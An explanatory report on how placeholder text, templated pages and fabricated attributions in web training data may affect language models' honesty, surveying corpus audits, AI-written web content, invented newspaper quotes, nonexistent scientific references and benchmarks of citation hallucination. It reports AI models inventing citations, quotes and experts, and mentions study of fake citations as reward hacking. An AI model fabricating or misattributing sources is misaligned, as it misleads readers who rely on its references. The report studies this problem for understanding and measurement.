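# Placeholder text and invented attributions in web training data, and their effect on language model honesty

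## What are placeholder text and fabricated attribution, and how could they affect a model's honesty?

Placeholder text is filler that a writer intends to replace before publishing, such as "lorem ipsum" or "[Your Name]". A fabricated attribution credits a statement to a person or work that does not exist, or to a real one that never made it. Both appear on the public web, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write mostly from web text. These models sometimes cite papers that do not exist and attribute quotes to people who never said them. They may have learned this from web pages that do the same, but that is hard to test because "the model learned it from bad text" can mean several different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

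Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide for volunteer editors, cites a discussion-page complaint about inaccuracies in "the article about [Entertainer's Name]" as one of several texts whose senders took a template from a chatbot and forgot to fill in the blanks. In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents for training models, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found two advertisements for holiday flights that differ only in the places (Halifax to Basel in one, Maui to Dubrovnik in the other), a month and the number of weekly flights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF "experts" within two months. After EFF tried to reach the site's listed contacts, the site ran another story quoting a nonexistent EFF executive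 director named Jared Cohen.

### Kinds of text

| Term | Meaning | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text | Filler that the writer meant to replace before publication, such as "lorem ipsum", "[Your Name]" or "your_module" | Nothing |
| Templated text | Many pages from one fixed wording in which only a few slots, such as a name or a place, change | Whatever the wording asserts, which may be true |
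| Unsourced attribution | A statement that rests on someone nobody can identify, as in "experts say" | Something no reader can check |
| Fabricated attribution | A statement that names as its source a person, quote or work that does not exist, or a real one that never made it | Something false about who said what |
| Fabricated citation | A reference, by a person or a model, to a work that does not exist | That the work exists |
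| Unsupported citation | A reference to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for | That the work backs the claim |

Placeholder text and templated text often come from the same tools. In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, ran a soccer report by an AI tool that printed the label WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT, in double square brackets, in place of the winners' nickname, as Michigan Public's *High schoolers can do what AI can't* (2023) recounts. If the tool had filled in the nickname, the result would have been an ordinary templated match report, dull and perhaps entirely accurate. Templated pages can serve worse purposes, such as what Google calls "doorway abuse", the practice of putting up pages for particular regions or cities that funnel visitors to a single page. But even those pages can be repetitive without containing a false quote or an invented source.

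Unsourced and fabricated attributions can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked 250 articles with expert quotes from five British newspapers and counted 24 experts who did not exist, could not be traced online or were not named in the article. That count includes both kinds of attribution. An expert with no trace online may be invented or may be a real person with a small practice and no website. The newspapers also had a record of printing such material, so the figure is a poor guide to the press in general.

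Placeholder text makes no claim while it sits in a template, but it can become a claim once published. A sample reference in a template shows how to punctuate a citation, but if it is left in a published reference list, readers will take it to mean that the article exists. The best-documented case predates chatbots. Elsevier, the academic publisher, illustrated its reference format with a made-up article by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly from 2000. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations of it in the Web of Science, a major citation index, nearly 90% of them from conference papers. Most likely, conference organisers handed out a template with the sample already in the reference list, and some authors forgot to delete it.

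Harzing and Kroonenberg also opened twelve of the most-cited papers that contained the reference. Eight of them cited it for a statement on an unrelated subject. They could not fully explain this, but suspected a mixture of faulty typesetting software and numbered references, which hide such errors from authors and editors.

Chatbots now produce half-filled references too. Wikipedia's guide reproduces one that has a full title and a retrieval date, but has INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30 in place of the URL and SOURCE_PUBLISHER in place of the publisher. The title might belong to a real document, but the reference gives readers no way to check.

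### How a web page becomes training data

Before any of this can influence a model, it has to survive a long process of selection. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, first downloads the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads, which supplied the majority of the pretraining corpus for the openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025). (A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a model first learns.)

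The next step is text extraction, in which a program separates the article from the menus, buttons and code saved with it. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which trained a Turkish model from scratch, used the raw files instead because the ready-made version contains leftover menus and boilerplate.

Filtering then removes most of the pool. The rules in *Olmo 3* drop pages that are very short or very long, contain too few letters and digits, or repeat themselves heavily. They also delete individual lines with stock phrases such as "items in cart". Together these steps removed 76% of the pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. Some developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page, and drop the pages with low scores.

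Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text, and it can happen at different stages of processing. *AICC* (2025), which describes a web corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), removes exact copies at the start and near copies at the end. Lee and colleagues used two methods. One finds any stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs verbatim in two places. The other estimates how much two whole pages overlap, measured as the number of distinct five-word sequences (including overlapping ones) that the pages share, divided by the number that occur in either. A search for identical pages misses the flight advertisements, but they score high on overlap.

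These steps work much better on some kinds of text in the table than on others. C4's developers filtered for placeholder text, which is simple when the filler is always the same string. Templated pages can be detected because they resemble one another. But a news article that quotes Mikko Kopponen of the EFF has a normal length, normal characters and no odd repetition, and none of the rules above involves checking whether Kopponen works there or exists. The pipeline is therefore likely to be good at catching text that looks broken but poor at catching well-formed false text, which matters more here.

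The remaining text is used for pretraining. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false, so the model learns to predict real and invented references in the same way. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which is further training on example answers, preferences or rewards, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. An invented citation in a chatbot's answer could therefore come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both.

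### Honesty about sources

A model is honest about its sources if it cites only works that exist and that contain what it cites them for, quotes only words that the speaker used, and admits when it has no source. A summary presented as a quote fails the second requirement, even if it represents the speaker's views fairly. Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, reports that the New York Times attributed a quote to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. The third requirement matters because a model with no source could otherwise satisfy the first two by writing "studies show", which names nothing that a reader could look up.

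Context decides whether an invented name is dishonest at all. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked commercial models to make up fictional experts and found that each model family has favourite names. A version of Anthropic's Claude from May 2025 produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers to 30 such requests. There is nothing wrong with that, since the requests were for fiction. But the same name tops the author list of 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, all of which claim publication in one of two journals that do not exist. (One of EFF's phantom staff, Sarah Chen, also shares a name with a stock character of Claude's. It is a common enough name that this proves little.)

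An invented source is also not necessarily a lie, because a lie, in the ordinary sense, needs a speaker who believes the statement is false. The conference authors who left Van der Geer in their reference lists published a falsehood, but as far as anyone can tell, they had no belief about whether it was true. The Zenodo uploads look different. Their records give dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps put 99% of them in March and April 2026, and Brzozowski and Chung conclude that somebody backdated them on purpose.

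For a language model, the comparable evidence has to come from outside the false citation. If a model supplies a reference but reliably identifies it as fake in fresh conversations, that is some reason to say it lied, though not a conclusive one, since models can give inconsistent answers for more ordinary reasons. A count of invented references gives no such reason, because it measures how often a model fails to be honest about sources in the sense above, not whether the model had any information that the sources were false.

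### Three effects that are easy to confuse

If a pretraining corpus contains a few hundred papers with the Van der Geer reference, the reference could affect the model in at least three ways.

The model might repeat a placeholder reference verbatim. Given a half-finished reference list in the right format, it might continue with "Van der Geer, J., Hanraads, J.A.J., Lupton, R.A." because that sequence followed similar text in training. To do this, it only needs to have memorized those tokens.

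The model might also form a false belief, in the loose sense that it treats the attribution as true however the question is worded. It would name Van der Geer when asked in Spanish who wrote about the craft of scientific papers in 2000. It would also say that the article exists if asked, and it might describe the journal. The error would no longer be tied to the original string, but it would still concern only one nonexistent article.

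Or the model might learn from the bad references a general habit of giving plausible citations, whether or not the sources exist. Asked for a source on soil acidity in Portugal, it would then produce an author, a title and a page range that appear nowhere in its training data.

Only the general habit would make a model broadly less honest about sources, and it is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Verbatim repetition is easier to demonstrate because a researcher can search the corpus for the model's output. Lee and colleagues did so and found that over 1% of the tokens a model produced without any prompt belonged to passages copied from its training data. But a search for copied text cannot find newly invented references, which are by definition absent from the corpus. A better memory for references could even lead a model to invent fewer of them, since citing a real paper unaided requires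 reproducing its authors, title and year exactly.

A subtler case comes from the work that led Brzozowski and Chung to their ghost names. They were examining models that had undergone further training on text written by Claude, and a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in them across five unrelated subject areas. A method that compares output probabilities to recover what such training has added was enough to reveal the name. It came from the training text, where Claude had used it throughout for its default fictional person, though other researchers might have attributed it to a general habit of the models. An invented expert can therefore pass from one model's writing into another model, which matters as AI-written pages take up more of the web. However, the finding involves only one name and does not show that the models became more likely to make up experts of their own. The training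 text was also a concentrated set of synthetic documents, whereas any one false name makes up a tiny fraction of a web corpus.

The difference also matters for remedies. Deleting every copy of the Van der Geer reference from the training data should stop a model from repeating it. But if the model has a general habit of fabricating references, it will supply another name instead. A model could also have this habit without ever having seen a fabricated reference, if the habit comes from how it learns to predict text or from its post-training.

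To test directly whether fabricated attributions teach a model to invent sources, researchers could train two models on corpora that differ only in their share of fabricated attributions, then ask both for sources on subjects the added text didn't cover. If the model trained on more fabrications invented more sources, repetition and false beliefs about particular names could not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for pretraining. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns repetition or belief in particular falsehoods.

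## How much of this text is on the web and in training corpora?

Repeated and templated text is very common in training corpora. AI-written text was nearly absent from the web before 2022 and now appears on about a quarter of crawlable pages. Well over 100,000 references to nonexistent works probably entered the scientific literature in 2025. But nobody has measured how much of a training corpus consists of fabricated attributions, so we can only guess from related counts like these. They indicate whether a model could have been trained on such text, but not what it would learn from it.

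### Corpora from before chatbots

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest audit of older corpora, covering ten of them, including C4. The audit software computed a short fingerprint of each document's text and treated documents with the same fingerprint as copies. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus built to reproduce Meta's LLaMA models, had at least one exact copy in the corpus. In The Pile, another widely used collection, more than 60% did, though its compilers had deliberately included some sources several times.

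These percentages overstate how much text is redundant, because they include the one copy of each document that a developer would keep. The Pile's 139 million duplicated documents fall into 64.6 million groups of identical texts. Deleting all but one copy from each group would remove about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus.

Most of this repeated text is boilerplate with no attribution. The most common duplicate in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages, is a forum's request that visitors register, with 1.8 million copies. The most common duplicate in RedPajama, with 213,900 copies, is a stub entry about a plant name. It does credit a source, the International Plant Names Index, but gives the place of publication as "null", which many programs print when a field is empty.

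The most repeated document in a major corpus has placeholder text where a source should be. A model could easily memorize this document, but it seems unlikely to teach a model to invent sources, because the template leaves the slot visibly unfilled instead of naming a plausible journal.

C4's developers removed exact duplicates, but the corpus still contains templated pages. Elazar and colleagues found them by plotting the number of documents of each length. In ordinary text that number changes smoothly, so a spike at one exact length suggests that many pages share a template. Some spikes came from a reverse phone lookup site with one page per phone number. Others came from pages that listed the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search engines. C4 also contains a lot of meaningless text, such as a row of ten question marks that occurs 9 million times.

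The machine-generated text of that period was different from today's. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked for it in C4, which comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. They focused on the site that contributed the most text, Google Patents, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than 10% of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. That is an upper bound on the machine-translated share, since applicants can often file their own translations as well. Some older patents had been converted from scanned pages to text by software and then machine-translated.

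The 10% is a share of patents, not of C4, and Dodge and colleagues did not look for machine-generated text on the rest of the web. A machine-translated patent may be garbled, but it is still a version of a real document with a real inventor, and translating it did not require making up a source. Chatbots can produce a page with no underlying document, which makes the later figures more worrying.

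### AI-written pages on today's web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-connected sites, so they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled each tier separately. A domain's PageRank rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to it. They then weighted the results to match the full snapshot, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

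AI detectors make mistakes, and at this scale the mistakes matter. If a share *p* of pages is AI-written, a detector will flag

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate,

where sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. To recover *p*, researchers need both error rates. For false positives, Visokay and colleagues used snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing text from language models, and treated every flag as an error. For sensitivity, they used collections of text that researchers had already labelled as human or AI.

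Their main detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages. At those rates, it would flag about 27% of pages if 32.8% were AI-written, which is their estimate for English-only pages in August 2026. Their actual model works on the same principle but adds a second detector for English pages and uses separate error rates for different kinds of page.

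The detector's false positives clustered within particular domains, which suggests that site templates were triggering it. The false-positive rate reached 28.5% on old pages that mixed English with another language. A study that reported only the share of flagged pages would therefore count some ordinary templated text as AI-written.

Most of the growth in AI text has come from obscure sites. The two least-connected tiers, which include the sites of dog walkers, roofers, local clubs and individuals, held about 71% of the pages but accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. In the bottom tier, 27.5% of pages had AI text, compared with 11.6% in the top tier. AI text also appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A corpus that draws on all kinds of sites will therefore include much more of this text than one that favours universities and government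 bodies.

The share is higher for new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took monthly samples for August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. For each address, they retrieved the oldest copy and ran a commercial detector on its longest paragraph. They kept only English paragraphs of at least 100 words.

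The two estimates are compatible because the web is mostly old pages. Suppose a web of 1,000 pages contains no AI text, and then 200 new pages appear, 35% of them AI-written. The share among new pages is 35%, but the share among all pages is 70 out of 1,200, or about 6%. The overall figure rises slowly at first and keeps rising even if the share among new pages stops growing. Working backwards from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues give, roughly 20% of all English-only pages had AI text in mid-2025, when Dolezal and colleagues were finding 35% among new ones. (The detectors and archives also differed, so the gap between these numbers has more than one cause.)

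The relevant figure depends on how a developer builds the training corpus. Before filtering, a corpus built from one recent crawl will contain roughly the same share of this text as all pages do. A corpus that combines crawls from many years will contain a smaller share, and one that favors fresh pages, perhaps to keep a model up to date, will contain a larger one.

Both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so a third study that used a different detector is a useful check. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites with Binoculars, which scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They required 15 suitable pages per site and called a site machine-dominant only if most of its informational prose looked machine-written. Their method wrongly gave that label to 0.12% of test sites from 2014.

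| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, any AI generation or editing | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in the period, with mostly machine-written prose | First half of 2025 | 25.0% |
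| He and Govindan | The same | First half of 2026 | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | All sites in the sample | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |

The apparent decline in 2026 is probably not real. He and Govindan made test sites with several of the year's newer models and found that Binoculars missed every site from some of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their figures are therefore increasingly loose lower bounds. Because they wanted continuous prose, they also discarded pages that failed the quality rules of Dolma, an open training corpus. Every page behind their estimates would therefore have passed at least one set of filters that developers use for training data.

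These percentages measure how much text is AI-written, not how much is false. They include, for example, a plumber's accurate description of services that a chatbot has polished. But He and Govindan also found a large source of fabricated attributions in a group of 18 sites that shared one advertising account, which means that the same owner collected the revenue. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts.

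Those 290,000 false bylines use only about 18 invented names. A model trained on the sites would see each name thousands of times and would probably memorize it. It might also learn that articles about eggs come with a named author. But the bylines amount to far fewer than 290,000 separate examples of someone inventing a source, and a false byline differs from a false quote inside an article.

### Quotes in newspapers

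Newspapers are a better place to look for false quotes. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 186,507 articles collected from the websites of 1,528 US newspapers in summer 2025. Pangram, a detector whose maker employs some of the researchers, flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was higher at small papers than at large ones, and higher for weather reports than for crime or war.

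The team then ran the detector on individual quotes, using only those of at least 50 tokens because detectors are unreliable on short passages. This left 30,462 articles. At least one quote looked AI-written in 23.9% of the AI-flagged articles and in 3.4% of the articles that looked human-written.

An AI-written quote may still be a real statement. If a school official asks a chatbot to draft a comment, approves it and emails it to a reporter, the official has, for a reader's purposes, made that statement. Russell and colleagues give an example from the Calexico Chronicle, a California paper. Its article on a school grant is apparently human-written but includes an AI-written quote that someone probably supplied to the reporter.

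AI-written quotes seem to appear often in articles written by people. Of the 1,376 articles with an AI-written quote, only 403 were AI-flagged. The other 973, about 70%, looked human-written, and their reporters presumably got the quote from a press release or an email. Among AI-flagged articles with long quotes, 76.1% had at least one that looked human-written. So whether a quote is flagged as AI-written is weak evidence about whether anybody said it.

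To check accuracy, the researchers had to read 100 articles that the detector had labelled fully AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. One of the 41 was a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting. Most of its quotes did not appear in the meeting transcript, although many resembled something a speaker had said. Quotes missing from the transcript count as fabricated attributions, even when they paraphrase the speaker fairly.

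The 41 also include quite different mistakes. One article got a Medicaid statistic wrong, and another, about the history of the newspaper that ran it, misstated how many days a week the newspaper is printed. Russell and colleagues list fabricated quotes as one typical error among several and do not count them separately, so the share of AI-generated articles with an invented quote could be well below 41%.

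Despite the eightfold difference, a developer who removed every AI-generated article from a corpus of local news might leave more than half of the flawed articles in place, because fully AI-generated articles made up only 5.2% of the collection. If the rates from the manual review held throughout, AI-generated articles with a hallucinated claim would be about 2% of all articles, and human-written ones with a false claim would be about 4.5%. The second figure is based on only five articles, so it could be off by a lot.

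### References to works that do not exist

References are easier to check than quotes, because databases list most published papers. The largest count is in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, for which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers estimate that these four sources gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025.

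The figure of 146,932 fake references is an estimate, not a count of individually identified fakes. The researchers looked up each title in two large databases, used a language model to set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then climbed. The researchers treated the old rate as the normal level of error and attributed the excess to AI. For example, if 1% of references failed before and 1.4% fail now, the method counts 0.4% of references as hallucinated.

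In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The annual total assumes that the trends up to August continued to December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplied nearly two thirds of the August count. The researchers examined a 10% sample of PubMed Central.

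The total is more likely to be too low than too high. The method checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even if the work itself can't be found, so the Van der Geer article from the first section, which has hundreds of citations, would probably count as real. Part of the excess could have another cause, such as a change in what people cite. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more failed references, as one would expect if chatbots were responsible.

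A paper with false references typically has a small number among many real ones, and few papers have mostly false references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking each one. The invented references often name invented authors, but when they name real ones, these tend to be people who already publish a lot.

Smaller audits of computer science conferences agree that the problem is growing, though they measure it differently. *GhostCite* (2026) covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues between 2020 and 2025, and flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references, or roughly 0.1%, as potentially problematic. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers at two major conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated.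 A third audit, summarized in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found such references in 0.28% of computational linguistics papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counts. A paper may have fifty references, so even if a tiny share of references are bad, a noticeable share of papers can contain at least one. *GhostCite* also averages over several years from before ChatGPT, and judges references by whether the title matches. Russinovich and colleagues also count references to real works if the author list is substantially wrong. Comparing fields therefore requires checking the unit, the years and the definition behind each figure.

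Most of these references seem to stay in the literature, where they can end up in training data. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get through arXiv moderation. Papers that the moderators reject do contain more nonexistent references (2.2% by August 2025), but it isn't very surprising that most get through, since moderators do not systematically audit reference lists.

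Journals catch few of the rest. The same researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still in the published versions. The problem extended beyond low-impact journals. Biomedical journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates of nonexistent references and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher rates, with no clear pattern in between.

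Citation databases help false references spread. Google Scholar may create an entry for a cited work even without a copy of it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks up a suspicious reference may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists. An automated checker or a chatbot with access to a search engine could make the same mistake.

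Invented references in papers can easily enter training data, because developers train on open-access papers. Two of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues audited, S2ORC and peS2o, are collections of academic papers. A newer edition of such a collection would include papers from 2025 with their nonexistent references, unless its compilers strip out reference lists. Nobody seems to have traced an invented reference from a chatbot to a paper, into a corpus and out of a later model. There is good evidence for the first few steps, but the idea that a later model would repeat the reference is still a plausible prediction.

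AI-written references may reinforce the habit of inventing references in later models, but they cannot be where it came from. The rate of failed references did not rise until 2023, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a report from that same year of ChatGPT inventing all five references in an answer on a medical topic. ChatGPT must have learned from text written before the increase. If bad references in the training data caused the original problem, they were older human errors, which were much rarer than the real references around them.

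### Is the web becoming less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence that web pages in general contain more errors or fewer sources as the amount of AI text online increases. Across their monthly samples, the correlation between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors was −0.19 (p = 0.27), so months with more AI text had, if anything, slightly fewer errors. The correlation with the number of outbound links was −0.12 (p = 0.48). Months with more AI text therefore had slightly fewer links, but this could easily be chance.

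The test of factual errors was small. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against them. Each annotator handled five pages, with some overlap, so the test covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With about 33 monthly values, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

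Suppose the web had followed the same pattern as the newspapers, with errors in 41% of AI-written pages and 5% of the rest. As the AI share rose from zero to 35%, the share of pages with an error would have risen from 5% to about 18%. A test of eight pages a month could easily miss even this large an increase, because it would mean going from one error every two or three months to one or two a month.

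The measure would also miss many fabricated attributions. Annotators could mark a claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence, and only refuted claims counted as errors. If a page quoted a nonexistent dietician, an annotator would search for the dietician, find nothing and mark the claim as lacking evidence, because documents rarely exist that refute an invented person.

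The count of links has a similar weakness. Dolezal and colleagues removed menus, headers and footers from each page, then divided the number of remaining links by the number of words. This shows whether writers are linking less, but not whether the links work, whether the linked pages exist or whether they support the text. A page with ten invented web addresses gets the same score as a page of the same length with ten good sources. A reference to a nonexistent journal article is not counted if it has no link.

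So the null results are weak evidence against a dramatic decline in accuracy, and provide almost no evidence about fabricated sources. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports Wikipedia assignments in university courses, checked for these more directly and found fake sources in 7% of the articles it had flagged as AI-written. That is far below the 41% for hallucinated claims in newspapers, though the two figures measure different things in very different groups of writers.

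Even when few sources are fake, some of the remaining citations may be unsupported. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than fake sources and harder to detect. A program can identify a nonexistent work by searching for its title, but somebody has to read a real work to tell whether it supports the claim.

### What nobody has counted

No published audit measures the share of quotes in a training corpus that have no real speaker. A team could take a few thousand quotes at random from an open corpus and try to trace each one, but many genuine quotes cannot be traced. A local reporter who phones a shopkeeper leaves no public transcript, and the shopkeeper may have no website. The result would be a range. The lower bound would count only quotes proven to be invented, the upper bound would count every quote that could not be traced, and the gap between them might be too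 wide to be useful. The check of British newspapers in the first section had the same difficulty with experts who left no trace online.

Placeholder text should be easier to count, since a program can search a corpus for "[Your Name]" or INSERT_SOURCE_URL. But a raw count would include both placeholders left in by mistake and those in deliberate templates, such as a guide to writing cover letters. Leftovers from chatbots certainly reach the web. He and Govindan describe a site whose car-maintenance guides, after ChatGPT's launch, each began with a stray piece of the formatting code that chatbots put around web pages they write. Nobody has reported how often such leftovers occur in a modern corpus.

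Wikipedia editors' tags for suspected AI-generated text are a weak guide to how common placeholders and invented sources are. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 such tags placed on the English edition between October 2024 and September 2026. About half came with a stated reason. Three editors placed around 70% of the tags, so the total depends largely on how much time a few volunteers had. A tag also records only an editor's suspicion that a chatbot wrote something, not whether the page, or the draft behind it, contained an unfilled template or an invented source.

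Some invented text is deliberate, such as the articles on Halupedia, and readers who know this are not misled. But when the site is crawled, its articles enter a corpus looking like any other reference article unless the page carries a notice and the text extraction keeps it. An audit of fabricated attributions would have to decide whether to include such pages. For training purposes it probably should, since the model receives the same tokens whatever the writer intended.

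## How often do models invent citations and quotes, and how is it measured?

How often a model invents sources depends heavily on the model, the task and the scoring rule. In one hard test of biomedical references without web search, about a third of the answers from models released in 2026 were invented. Leading models from later that year almost never invented sections of Thai law. Search tools help a lot, but models that use them still sometimes cite web addresses that never existed, or real pages that do not support the claim. Bad training text might explain this behaviour. The rates alone are weak evidence about the cause, but some details of the tests are relevant to it.

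### How a citation test works

In a full test, the researcher gives a model a prompt that calls for sources, extracts each reference from the answer, looks it up in databases of published work, and judges whether the work supports the claim. Most large audits skip the last step because it requires reading the source.

Even the third step involves choices, since a model often gets part of a reference right. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compare each reference with possible matches in two databases and compute a score:

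*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference name. Each is between 0 and 1. A reference counts as existing if it scores at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and as unresolved in between.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead call a reference verifiable if its title matches a real paper and it includes a working identifier for that paper, such as a DOI (a permanent code that publishers assign to articles). They then check the journal, year and authors separately.

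"Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT" is a real article that Walters and Wilder published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. A chatbot might cite it with the right DOI but make one of the following mistakes.

| Mistake | Zhao, Tang and Qian | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the year as 2020 | 0.85, existing | Verifiable, but wrong year |
| Replaces both authors with invented ones | 0.80, unresolved | Verifiable, but wrong authors |
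| Invents the title and the authors | 0.44, fabricated | Fabricated |
| Gives a perfect reference, but for the claim that chatbots never invent sources | 1.00, existing | Correct in every field |

The score in the third row is based on an assumed 40% similarity between the invented title and the real one. If the chatbot had invented the title but kept the real authors, the score would have been 0.64, which counts as unresolved, even though no such article exists. The last row shows an unsupported citation, which neither method can detect.

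Unresolved references include both invented and real ones. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 references by hand, including 35 that their program had left unresolved. Of those 35, they found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, and they could not determine the status of the other 15.

A real work can also look invented if the databases don't list it. Academic indexes do not cover US court opinions, for example, so *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of post-training, checks cases against a legal database and classifies those without a match as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

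### References from memory

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder, who had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, though both models are long obsolete.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger audit of 69,557 citations from ten models by six developers. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields. A program looked up each reference in three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. By that standard, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample left out the developers' largest models.

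The threshold of 80 is probably too strict. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the combined rate for all ten models from about 42% to 17%. Most of the "hallucinated" references in the headline figures were therefore probably real papers with mistakes in the details.

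The audit's overall failure rate of 42% probably also understates how often models fail when they recall references from memory. When prompts asked for recent papers, 74.1% of references failed the strict test, compared with 55.0% when they asked for seminal ones. Both figures are above 42%, so the total must include other references. These probably came from a task in which the model received a list of real papers and had to choose five, where failures would be rare.

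The strict rate varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that models do better in fields with more freely available papers because their training data contains more of those papers. If so, many invented citations come from a shortage of real references rather than from exposure to false ones. However, the audit did not measure what the models had trained on, and fields also differ in how well databases cover them.

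Naser also reports that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that prompts cause models to fabricate. But the instructions for those answers prohibited citing specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would cite something, real or invented, without it.

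References that failed the check listed fewer authors than verified ones (1.81 on average, compared with 2.07), included "et al." less often (5% compared with 22%) and gave slightly more recent dates. A classifier that used only surface features like these could rank a random failed reference above a random verified one about 88% of the time, or 83% for models it had not seen in training. Since so many of the failed references were probably real, the classifier may have learned to detect carelessly written references as much as invented ones.

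Titles that several models gave were also more likely to be real. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. Real papers appear in different models' training data, while each model tends to invent its own fake ones. Some of the agreement may be an artefact, though, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often pick the same ones.

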